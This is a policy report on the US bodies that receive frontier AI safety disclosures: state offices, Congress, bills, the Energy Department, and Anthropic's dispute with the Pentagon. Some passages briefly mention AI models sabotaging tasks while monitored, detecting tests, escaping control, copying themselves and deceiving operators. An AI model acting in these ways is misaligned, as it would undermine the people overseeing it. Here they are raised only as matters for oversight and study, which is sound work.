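California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It expressly covers internal use, which avoids part of the European argument. However, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) only have to give Cal OES summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. A company might write a hundred pages of test results and submit two pages of conclusions, which an outside expert would struggle to check.

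Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that this urgent report goes to whichever authority is appropriate. The police might therefore hear of the most dangerous incidents well before Cal OES does. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, so the office may learn what a company has left out.

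Both kinds of submission are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES or the state attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The rules for internal-use summaries are stricter. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause on sharing reports does not mention the summaries.

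Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature a public annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies build frontier models that anonymity will be hard to preserve. A useful description of an unusual incident would probably identify the developer to anyone who follows the news, but legislators would learn almost nothing from a bare count of incidents. The report also covers only incidents, so it will leave out what companies have said about the models they use internally.

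Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company fails to send a report, the office that receives the reports therefore has to persuade the attorney general to act.

### New York's Department of Financial Services

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through two versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first in December 2025, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had already agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026.

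Under the original bill, the state attorney general could read companies' unredacted safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that, under the amendments, developers' reports will instead go to a new office within DFS. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that the law did not give this office a name.

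New York's final law follows California's in most respects, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The main difference for incident reports is the 72-hour deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days. A company that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline, and will then have little reason to delay its report to California. New York's law could therefore speed up disclosure to Cal OES without any change to California's law.

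Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes two channels the office must set up, including one for incident reports from developers and the public. New York's general freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and details whose release would endanger computer security. Because the amendments closely follow California's law, the office can probably also share incident reports with the governor, legislators and federal agencies.

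DFS will have more independence than Cal OES. It can write rules under the act and enforce some provisions itself, while the attorney general enforces others. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for later ones. The power to write rules may matter more than the fines. If the first reports contain too little detail to be useful, DFS could try to require more, whereas Cal OES would probably have to ask the legislature to change the law.

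### Whether these offices can judge a capability finding

Cal OES mainly coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes, which does not prepare its officials to evaluate disclosures about frontier AI. Suppose a developer tells the agency that an unreleased model can now do most of a junior AI researcher's work, and that the company's monitoring caught nine out of ten sabotage attempts in a test. An official would need to know how realistic the test was, whether the model could detect that it was a test, and what the missed attempts could have led to.

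The office has some relevant experience. It houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which collects and distributes warnings about computer attacks. DFS is also better suited to the job than its name suggests. Since 2017, it has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and its examiners are used to reading confidential documents that companies are reluctant to share. But as Alston & Bird observed, DFS now has authority over large AI developers outside financial services. Its earlier work did not require it to assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

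California and New York could each easily afford to hire the specialists they need, but might find it harder to recruit them. At CAISI's rate of about half a million dollars per member of staff, five specialists would cost a state about $2.5 million a year. New York's law creates an office for such staff, and DFS already charges the banks and insurers it supervises for the cost of supervision. But the AI Office, Britain's institute and CAISI are all looking for the same people, and a state office that receives short summaries and has no models to test would offer them less interesting work.

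A state could instead consult outsiders, as the AI Office does with its Scientific Panel. California has some of the world's best university computer science departments, and Cal OES could let a few professors read the internal-use summaries if it decided they needed to know the contents. But many of the best-informed academics have worked for the developers or received money from them, so it would have to check for conflicts of interest before sharing one company's secrets with someone who advises another.

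Forwarding is the easiest option, and it works reasonably well for incident reports. Cal OES could send a report of a hacking incident to CISA, or to CAISI if it wanted technical advice, within a day of receiving it. But someone must first recognize that the report matters. A clerk can see the importance of a report that mentions deaths, but might miss an equally important one that contains only a model's unexpectedly high score on an obscure test. Forwarding is least useful for internal-use summaries, the disclosures that need the most expertise, because there are limits on sharing them.

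California requires only four items in an incident report, and even a specialist could not judge a capability from a date and a short description. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand the underlying tests or access to the model. The AI Office can demand both, so its 40 safety staff can obtain the details that a vague report leaves out. Giving Cal OES similar powers would probably improve the disclosures it receives more than hiring five specialists under the present law.

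The state offices are still useful in a more limited way, because they give companies a fixed deadline and create a dated official record, which the White House's dealings in June lacked. If a disaster followed, investigators could establish what the company had told the state and when. A recipient can keep that record without the understanding of the model it would need to prevent the disaster.

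### If federal rules replaced the state recipients

Either state could make a federal agency the first recipient of incident reports without repealing its law. Cal OES can decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets incident reporting standards at least as strict as California's, even if the federal standard does not require reports to go to California. A developer that chooses to comply with the federal standard then satisfies the state's requirement. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives. The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October might be a candidate, in which case reports owed to Cal OES could go to an intelligence agency instead.

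Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, would take the choice away from the states. National Law Review noted that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override the state laws and name a federal recipient in the same bill. If it overrode them without naming one, no American office would have a general legal right to incident reports from frontier developers, although American companies would still have to send them to the AI Office in Brussels.

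## Congress

Only Congress can pass a law naming a federal recipient, and it had not done so by early December 2026. Congress could also receive disclosures. Its members answer directly to voters and can question the officials who handle disclosures, but few members have technical staff, and they are not allowed to repeat much of what the intelligence agencies tell them.

### What legislators can do with a disclosure

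An agency can respond to a dangerous capability only with the powers it already has. In June, the Commerce Department had export controls, so it treated Anthropic's models as exports. Congress can pass a law that fits the problem, such as a reporting requirement or an authority to halt a model, and can apply it to developers that refuse voluntary agreements. Congress also sets the testers' funding.

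Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and lying to them is a crime. A House committee got Jeffrey Kessler to say that the June controls had gone through no interagency review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in both chambers over the alleged diversion of chips to China. Congress can evidently put heavy pressure on a technology company when it has specific allegations. It has mostly lacked such allegations about frontier models, as Representative Lieu complained.

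The Constitution also protects what members say in their legislative work, whereas an NSA employee who made classified documents public would risk prison. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into its record. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not question him about it.

### How information reaches Congress

A public report is the simplest way to inform Congress, because every member and aide can read it without a clearance. CAISI published its evaluations this way until June. A law can also require an official to notify specific leaders or committees by a deadline, though the official usually decides whether the facts require notice.

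Classified briefings go to fewer people in Congress, and which people depends largely on the agency that first receives the disclosure. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, while the House Science and Senate Commerce committees oversee CAISI. The Treasury answers mainly to the tax and banking committees. A company that takes an encryption finding to the NSA therefore also largely decides which legislators are briefed, probably without thinking about it.

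The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is better suited to checking how the recipient handles a disclosure than to handling one itself. It has a legal right to most federal agencies' records, so it could examine how officials chose trusted partners or whether they treated similar models alike. But its audits usually take months, intelligence agencies have often resisted them, and it cannot normally demand records from a private developer.

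Whistleblowers can tell Congress what neither the company nor the agency wants it to know. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees, normally after going to an inspector general. Company employees have weaker protection. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups cited several whistleblower accounts from the summer and wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do. That seems a little strong, since some developers and Britain's institute had published test results before launches, though they chose what to release.

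### The Gang of Eight

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities. For especially sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Presidents have sometimes limited briefings on other secret programs to the same group, known as the Gang of Eight.

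It is uncertain how far these rules cover AI disclosures. The NSA's use of a model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks is plainly an intelligence activity. It is less clear whether a company's loan of a model for testing counts as one. CAISI's tests do not trigger the duty because CAISI is not an intelligence agency.

Members of Congress who learn something in a secret briefing can seldom act on it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on an NSA program that monitored communications without warrants, but he could not consult staff or lawyers about it. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and felt unable to evaluate the program, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter. The program continued, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more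 than two years later. A member who was told in secret that an AI model had weakened a common cipher would have the same problem, and the mathematics would be harder to evaluate.

Congress tightened the rules in 2010. A president who limits a briefing on a covert operation must now give reasons, reconsider after 180 days and provide the other committee members with a general description. The intelligence committees can also start a process to publish classified information over the president's objection, but they have hardly ever done so, and publication can require a vote of the full chamber. Members can try to cut a program's funding, although they may have to persuade colleagues without telling them why.

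### Three House bills

Three House bills from the summer of 2026 would put disclosures on a legal footing. All three would send them to the Commerce Department.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Commerce secretary | New under secretary of commerce for AI security | CAISI, under a new name |
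| Companies' deadline | 7 days | 72 hours | None, since disclosure is voluntary |
| What Congress receives | Notice to ten leaders and committee chairs | Anonymized yearly report; copies of emergency orders within three days | Yearly report on the center and on emerging capabilities |
| Progress | Introduced in June | Introduced in July, then revised | Approved by committee in June |

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

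The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the commerce secretary 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had occurred.

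Despite its name, the bill covers capabilities as well as incidents. A developer would have to report that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, even if nobody had used it that way. It would also have to report evidence that a model could automate AI research without prompting, if it believed this had serious implications for security. Near-misses in which only luck had prevented harm would have to be reported too. The state laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, so Commerce would learn more, and sooner, than California's Office of Emergency Services does.

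The secretary could subpoena records and impose fines of up to $2 million a day. In exchange, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company, except to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself. Prosecutors could still rely on facts they obtained independently. These protections largely address companies' fear that a candid report will be used against them in court, but they might also keep a regulator from acting on a pattern of minor failures that none of the exceptions covers.

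Commerce would have to inform ten members of Congress about reports: the House speaker and minority leader, both Senate party leaders, and the chairs of six committees. The list leaves out the ranking minority members of those committees, even the two who belong to the Gang of Eight. If one party controlled both chambers, eight of the ten would belong to that party.

If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform Congress. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, lists evidence of autonomous self-improvement among the incidents that would lead to this notice, but the bill's text does not single it out. A company that found such evidence in a contained test might have no imminent risk to report.

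The rule for less urgent cases seems to contain a drafting mistake. Commerce has 30 days to notify Congress of a report "under paragraph (2)," but paragraph 2 of that subsection covers the supplemental reports that companies send as they learn more. On a strict reading, Congress might not be told about a worrying capability unless the company filed a supplemental report. The drafters probably meant to cover all other reports, in which case Congress could learn of a capability up to 37 days after the company did.

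The bill does not require Commerce to give the ten people a copy of the report, and it has no rule on whether they may consult their staff or colleagues. Without such a rule, cautious lawyers might advise them to tell nobody, which would put them in much the same position as Rockefeller even when the report was unclassified.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They had developed the bill as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

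The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had occurred. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if no one was harmed. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to join a federal registry, disclose their main owners and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they followed their own safety framework.

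For the largest developers, a licensed verification organization would also judge at least every six months whether the framework was good enough. The GAO would report each year on these organizations and their independence from the industry. The bill does not direct the GAO to examine what the models can do or how Commerce handles the reports.

Congress would learn little from the incident reports. The under secretary would send it one report a year, beginning by January 2028, containing only combined and anonymized information. State attorneys general, however, could opt in to receive the incident reports themselves. A state official could therefore read about a model's escape within days, while a congressional committee chair would have to request or subpoena the report, or wait for a summary without names. The Senate would also lose its usual chance to question an under secretary before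 confirmation, because the commerce secretary alone would make the appointment.

The bill does not protect whistleblowers, though the broader proposal did. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, and an employee could presumably use the same channel. But if the company identified the employee, the bill would not stop it from firing them.

Under the bill, Congress would get much better information when the government stopped a model. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Within three days, four committees would receive the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment, in unclassified form as far as practicable. Under this procedure, the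 committees would have had the government's reasons for the June 12 order against Anthropic by the following Monday. The four do not include the intelligence committees, which is odd because the bill allows a classified annex.

### Overriding the executive

The July text would also have made these orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used another method. But the clause depends on the reason officials give, so an administration that described its concern as "diversion risks," as Lutnick did in June, might avoid the clause.

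The bill gives Congress no power to cancel an order it disagrees with. Congress once wrote laws that let one or both chambers overturn an executive decision by a simple vote, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that this was unconstitutional. To overturn a decision now, Congress has to pass a new law or joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

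Expiry dates can avoid part of this difficulty. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act would last 90 days, but the secretary could keep renewing them by making a new finding each time. If Congress had to approve renewals, the administration would need to persuade legislators to continue a restriction. Congress could limit secrecy similarly, for example by ending the NSA's power to withhold a company's finding after six months unless legislators extended it. But a deadlocked Congress could then let a dangerous model back onto the market, or expose a method of attack, by failing to vote. Expiry therefore makes more sense for restrictions whose main cost is commercial than for secrecy, because disclosure cannot be undone.

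### A law for CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and rename the agency again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. It would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation, though the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

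The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), drafted for the committee, addresses some of the center's problems. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, so officials could no longer exclude the center. The director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The center could also hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which might help recruitment a little.

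The bill would make it only slightly harder for the White House to silence the center. It lets the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate," but an official who can replace the director can influence that decision. A duty to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, with exceptions for dangerous details, would give more protection. Information from companies would remain confidential unless they agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate them. The center would still have no power to compel anything.

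The bill allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the center, so a secretary who liked the present arrangement could skip it. The study would consider only transferring the center to another agency within the department or making it an agency of its own there. It would not have to consider moving the center to the White House or the Energy Department, or making it independent.

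The yearly report to Congress could be more useful. It would give two committees an assessment of new capabilities that AI systems have or might plausibly gain in the coming years, focusing on those most important for national security. This is the only provision in the three bills that requires regular reports to Congress on what models can do rather than on what has gone wrong. But models change within months, so a yearly assessment would need updates.

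The Senate has its own version, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported in February that Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, were reintroducing it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk. Congress has still not given CAISI a legal basis, though this may be the least controversial step it could take on frontier AI.

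### Stronger bills and the calendar

Congress's usual difficulty is getting a bill to a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was still in the two committees that had received it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Meanwhile, the proposals grew stronger. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*,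 Roll Call, 2026).

By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation program and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would do the most to change who learns about a model first. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. They could see a capability without waiting for the company to decide it was worth reporting. CAISI could also limit how fast companies increased their models' capabilities. Most of the rules would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

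Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations for testing. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill, which left the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

Commerce is the recipient in all three bills, whereas Executive Order 14409 gave the deciding role to the NSA. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would rely on the Energy Department. Commerce's place in so many bills suggests that legislators who have thought about the matter mostly want a civilian recipient with legal powers, which no federal office currently is. It does not prove that Commerce is the best choice, since drafters tend to build on existing offices and their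 own committees.

Every bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only a month before that date, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Congress could instead attach a reporting duty to the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for decades. The 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend was enacted as part of a defense bill.

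### What Congress was told in 2026

Most members learned about frontier models from company announcements and news reports, like everyone else. The Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for members, explained Executive Order 14409 in a paper on July 9. It pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse in 2027. It was also unclear which agencies had the resources to build the benchmark. The paper warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

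These were useful questions for a hearing, but they concerned the order's public text. The paper contained no information about what any particular model could do. Members might have found answers to some of the questions in the withheld framework.

Letters from individual members produced little visible result. The June letter from Senator Budd's office did not bring CAISI's reports back, whether or not the White House replied. A letter has no legal force unless a committee is willing to follow it with a subpoena, and the majority party usually decides whether to issue one. The change of control in January may therefore matter more for oversight of the White House than any pending bill.

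### Leaks, partisanship and staff

Officials have a reason to limit what they tell Congress, because it has 535 voting members and a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. In June, Senator Warner publicly repeated what the NSA's director had told him about Mythos. But the executive branch also leaks. Anonymous officials have supplied much of what the public knows about the government's dealings with AI companies.

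The risk also depends on what legislators receive. Legislators deciding whether hospitals need money to replace their encryption need to know which systems are weak, how long replacement will take and how confident the experts are. They do not need to know the method of attack. Agencies could give a committee the conclusions and withhold the dangerous details, provided someone the committee trusted could check that the conclusions were sound.

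Partisanship could distort what members do with a finding. A report about Anthropic might have been used against the company in its quarrel with the administration, and a chair from the president's party might not want to hold a hearing about a White House mistake. The unanimous vote on H.R. 9363 suggests that AI testing has not yet deeply divided the parties. Notifying the chair and the senior minority member of each committee at the same time would be an easy safeguard, and Moran's bill could adopt it by adding six names to its list.

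Lack of expertise is harder to fix. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies and was still "far from an expert." He doubted that everyone in Congress had been doing the same. A typical aide in a member's office covers several subjects and could not judge whether a cyber test was realistic.

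Aides with clearances would help with secret disclosures. Since 2021 each senator has been able to have one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence. But these aides may know little about AI, and an agency can still exclude them from a briefing. The intelligence committees could get more help from a few technical specialists with a guaranteed right to attend, since even one could have told Rockefeller which questions to ask.

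Some people want Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science from the 1970s until 1995. The office was overseen by a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and this balance helped both parties trust its work. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so a new appropriation could bring it back. By the end, it cost a little over $20 million a year, not adjusted for inflation, which is about what H.R. 9363 would authorize for CAISI.

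The old office often took a year or more over a study, which would be too slow when the government has a model for 30 days. A new office would need a small team that could advise a committee within a week, and it would compete for staff with CAISI and the companies. Congress could expand the GAO's existing technology assessment team faster than it could set up a new office. Either office would also need a legal right to see the agencies' test results, because without it the experts would have to rely on the same company announcements as the members they advised.

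## The Energy and Defense Departments and the path to nationalization

Most of the bills in Congress would send disclosures to the Commerce Department. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would send them to the Energy Department, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would let the department demand the models themselves, and it also mentions nationalization, meaning government ownership of AI developers.

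### What developers would hand over

The bill covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The bill would apply to a company as soon as it took steps to start such a training run. The company would then have to join a new testing program and give the energy secretary, on request, whatever the program needed. That could include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its design and training.

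Nobody could release a covered model without meeting these duties. Publishing a model's weights counts as release, but internal use does not. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day with no upper limit, so a developer in violation for a year would owe at least $365 million.

A developer that supplied everything requested could release its model even if the model did badly in testing. But the bill doesn't limit how long testing may take or how often the secretary may ask for more, so an official who disliked a model could probably delay it with repeated requests. *Review* (2025), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog about security rules, called the arrangement "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation.

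Energy would have 90 days to set up the program. It would send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight within 360 days of the bill's enactment, drawing on about nine months of test results. The plan would cover models' ability to copy themselves, deceive their operators and automate AI research, among other things. Energy would update it at least once a year until the program expired after seven years. Congress gets nothing comparable under Executive Order 14409. However, the tests would be classified, and the bill does not require an unclassified version of the plan.

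The bill mentions nationalization in a single clause. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The bill defines superintelligence roughly as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work on its own for long periods, and perhaps modify itself to escape human control. Officials who might end up running the companies would advise on whether the government should own them, though the clause would not let anyone take over a company.

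### Why the Energy Department

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), the bill's sponsors complained that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported." The bill does not explain why the Energy Department should check them, but the case is fairly easy to make.

The Energy Department's weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia employ thousands of scientists with clearances. Some of them know which facts would help someone build a nuclear bomb, and a company cannot lawfully assemble that knowledge itself. The laboratories also run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and have experience with commercial models on secure machines. OpenAI installed a model on a Los Alamos supercomputer in 2025. Because contractors operate the laboratories, the laboratories can pay more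 than most government offices. The department also has much less use for a secret software flaw than the NSA does.

The bill pleased some of the people who most fear superintelligence, including MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill "an exciting step" and found only a handful of small problems.

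One practical objection is that the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, so the laboratories would have to take people and computers from other work.

The power to collect weights is a bigger problem. A department that held the weights of every leading American model would be a major target for spies. The bill has no rules on how Energy must store them, when it must delete them, or whether it may share them with other agencies. It also doesn't forbid Energy to use the models for its own work, which matters because the department runs an AI program, the Genesis Mission, to speed up scientific research. The bill would be safer if it made supervised testing on a company's own computers the norm, since testers could do most of their work that way.

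The Energy Department is not independent of the president either. In March 2026, because of a dispute that did not involve the department, its nuclear weapons agency told staff to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. The agency had been testing those models for nuclear risks since 2024, and it is unclear whether the pause affected the tests.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

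The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, contains the NSA and is a large customer for frontier models. Its agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a relationship that was good at first. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

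That fall the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model was not safe for either purpose.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable.

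Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal decision followed on March 3 and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic was hostile and might disable or alter Claude during military operations. On March 4, he emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

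### What the courts decided

The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law Hegseth had cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

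A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was presumably relying on the second designation, made under a 2018 federal purchasing law. Anthropic had challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court had refused to suspend it while considering the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict.

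The appeals court upheld the second designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. The ruling does not revive Trump's order to all agencies or the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

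The two rulings concern different statutes, but they also disagree about whether the Constitution allowed the department's actions. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

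### Disclosing to a customer

The dispute was about contract terms and public criticism. Anthropic had not reported a dangerous capability, so the case is not evidence that the Pentagon punishes companies for reporting one. The department also had a real concern, because an officer planning an operation would want to know beforehand what the software may be used for. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

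Still, Anthropic had told the department what its model could not safely do, which is a kind of capability disclosure. Hegseth replied that the concerns were "understandable," but that many other suppliers had never raised them. Companies competing for military contracts could easily conclude that they should keep quiet about their models' weaknesses.

The appeals court's reasoning adds to this problem. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A developer that reports odd behavior in its model gives the department evidence of that unpredictability. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision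 leaves all contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

In his memo, Michael even faulted Anthropic because its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. One executive had put the question to a contractor, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object. But asking is the only way Anthropic can find out what happens to its models. It cannot see what the department asks Claude, and its limits on use exist only in the contract. A company that lent the NSA an unreleased model for testing on classified networks would be in much the same position, and would probably never know if someone used the model for spying.

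Michael is also the official the White House's task force asked in October to design a system for reporting breaches and bypassed safeguards. If those reports go to the Pentagon, AI companies would be reporting their failures to a department that buys from Anthropic's competitors and is still fighting Anthropic in court.

Despite the quarrel, Anthropic briefed senior officials in several agencies on Mythos before making it available outside the company. The NSA and NASA soon began using it, according to news reports Lin cited. This was possible because Anthropic could talk to officials outside the Pentagon's leadership. If the Defense Department had been the only recipient, a contract dispute could have kept the whole government from learning about Mythos.

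### From secrecy to ownership

Some opponents of security channels fear that these channels lead to state control. They argue that officials who learn in secret that a model is dangerous would demand access to it, and that what they found would persuade them to restrict its release. The officials would then want a say in the research that produces such models, and eventually it would seem simpler to own the companies.

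| Step | What happened in 2026 | Has it occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret knowledge | Companies privately told the NSA and CAISI about encryption weaknesses | Yes |
| Demand for access | The Pentagon demanded Claude for all lawful uses; an NSA official asked for "all the models" | Yes, though nobody used a law to compel it |
| Restrictions on release | Export controls on Mythos and Fable; reported rejections of other models | Yes |
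| Direction of research | The NSA asked companies to pause cryptography research and drafted rules for it | Partly |
| Ownership | OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5% stake | No reported deal |

Four of the five steps have happened at least in part, but they mostly did not cause one another. The export controls followed a complaint from Amazon about a model already on sale. The Pentagon demanded wider use of Claude because it found the model useful, not because of a secret test result.

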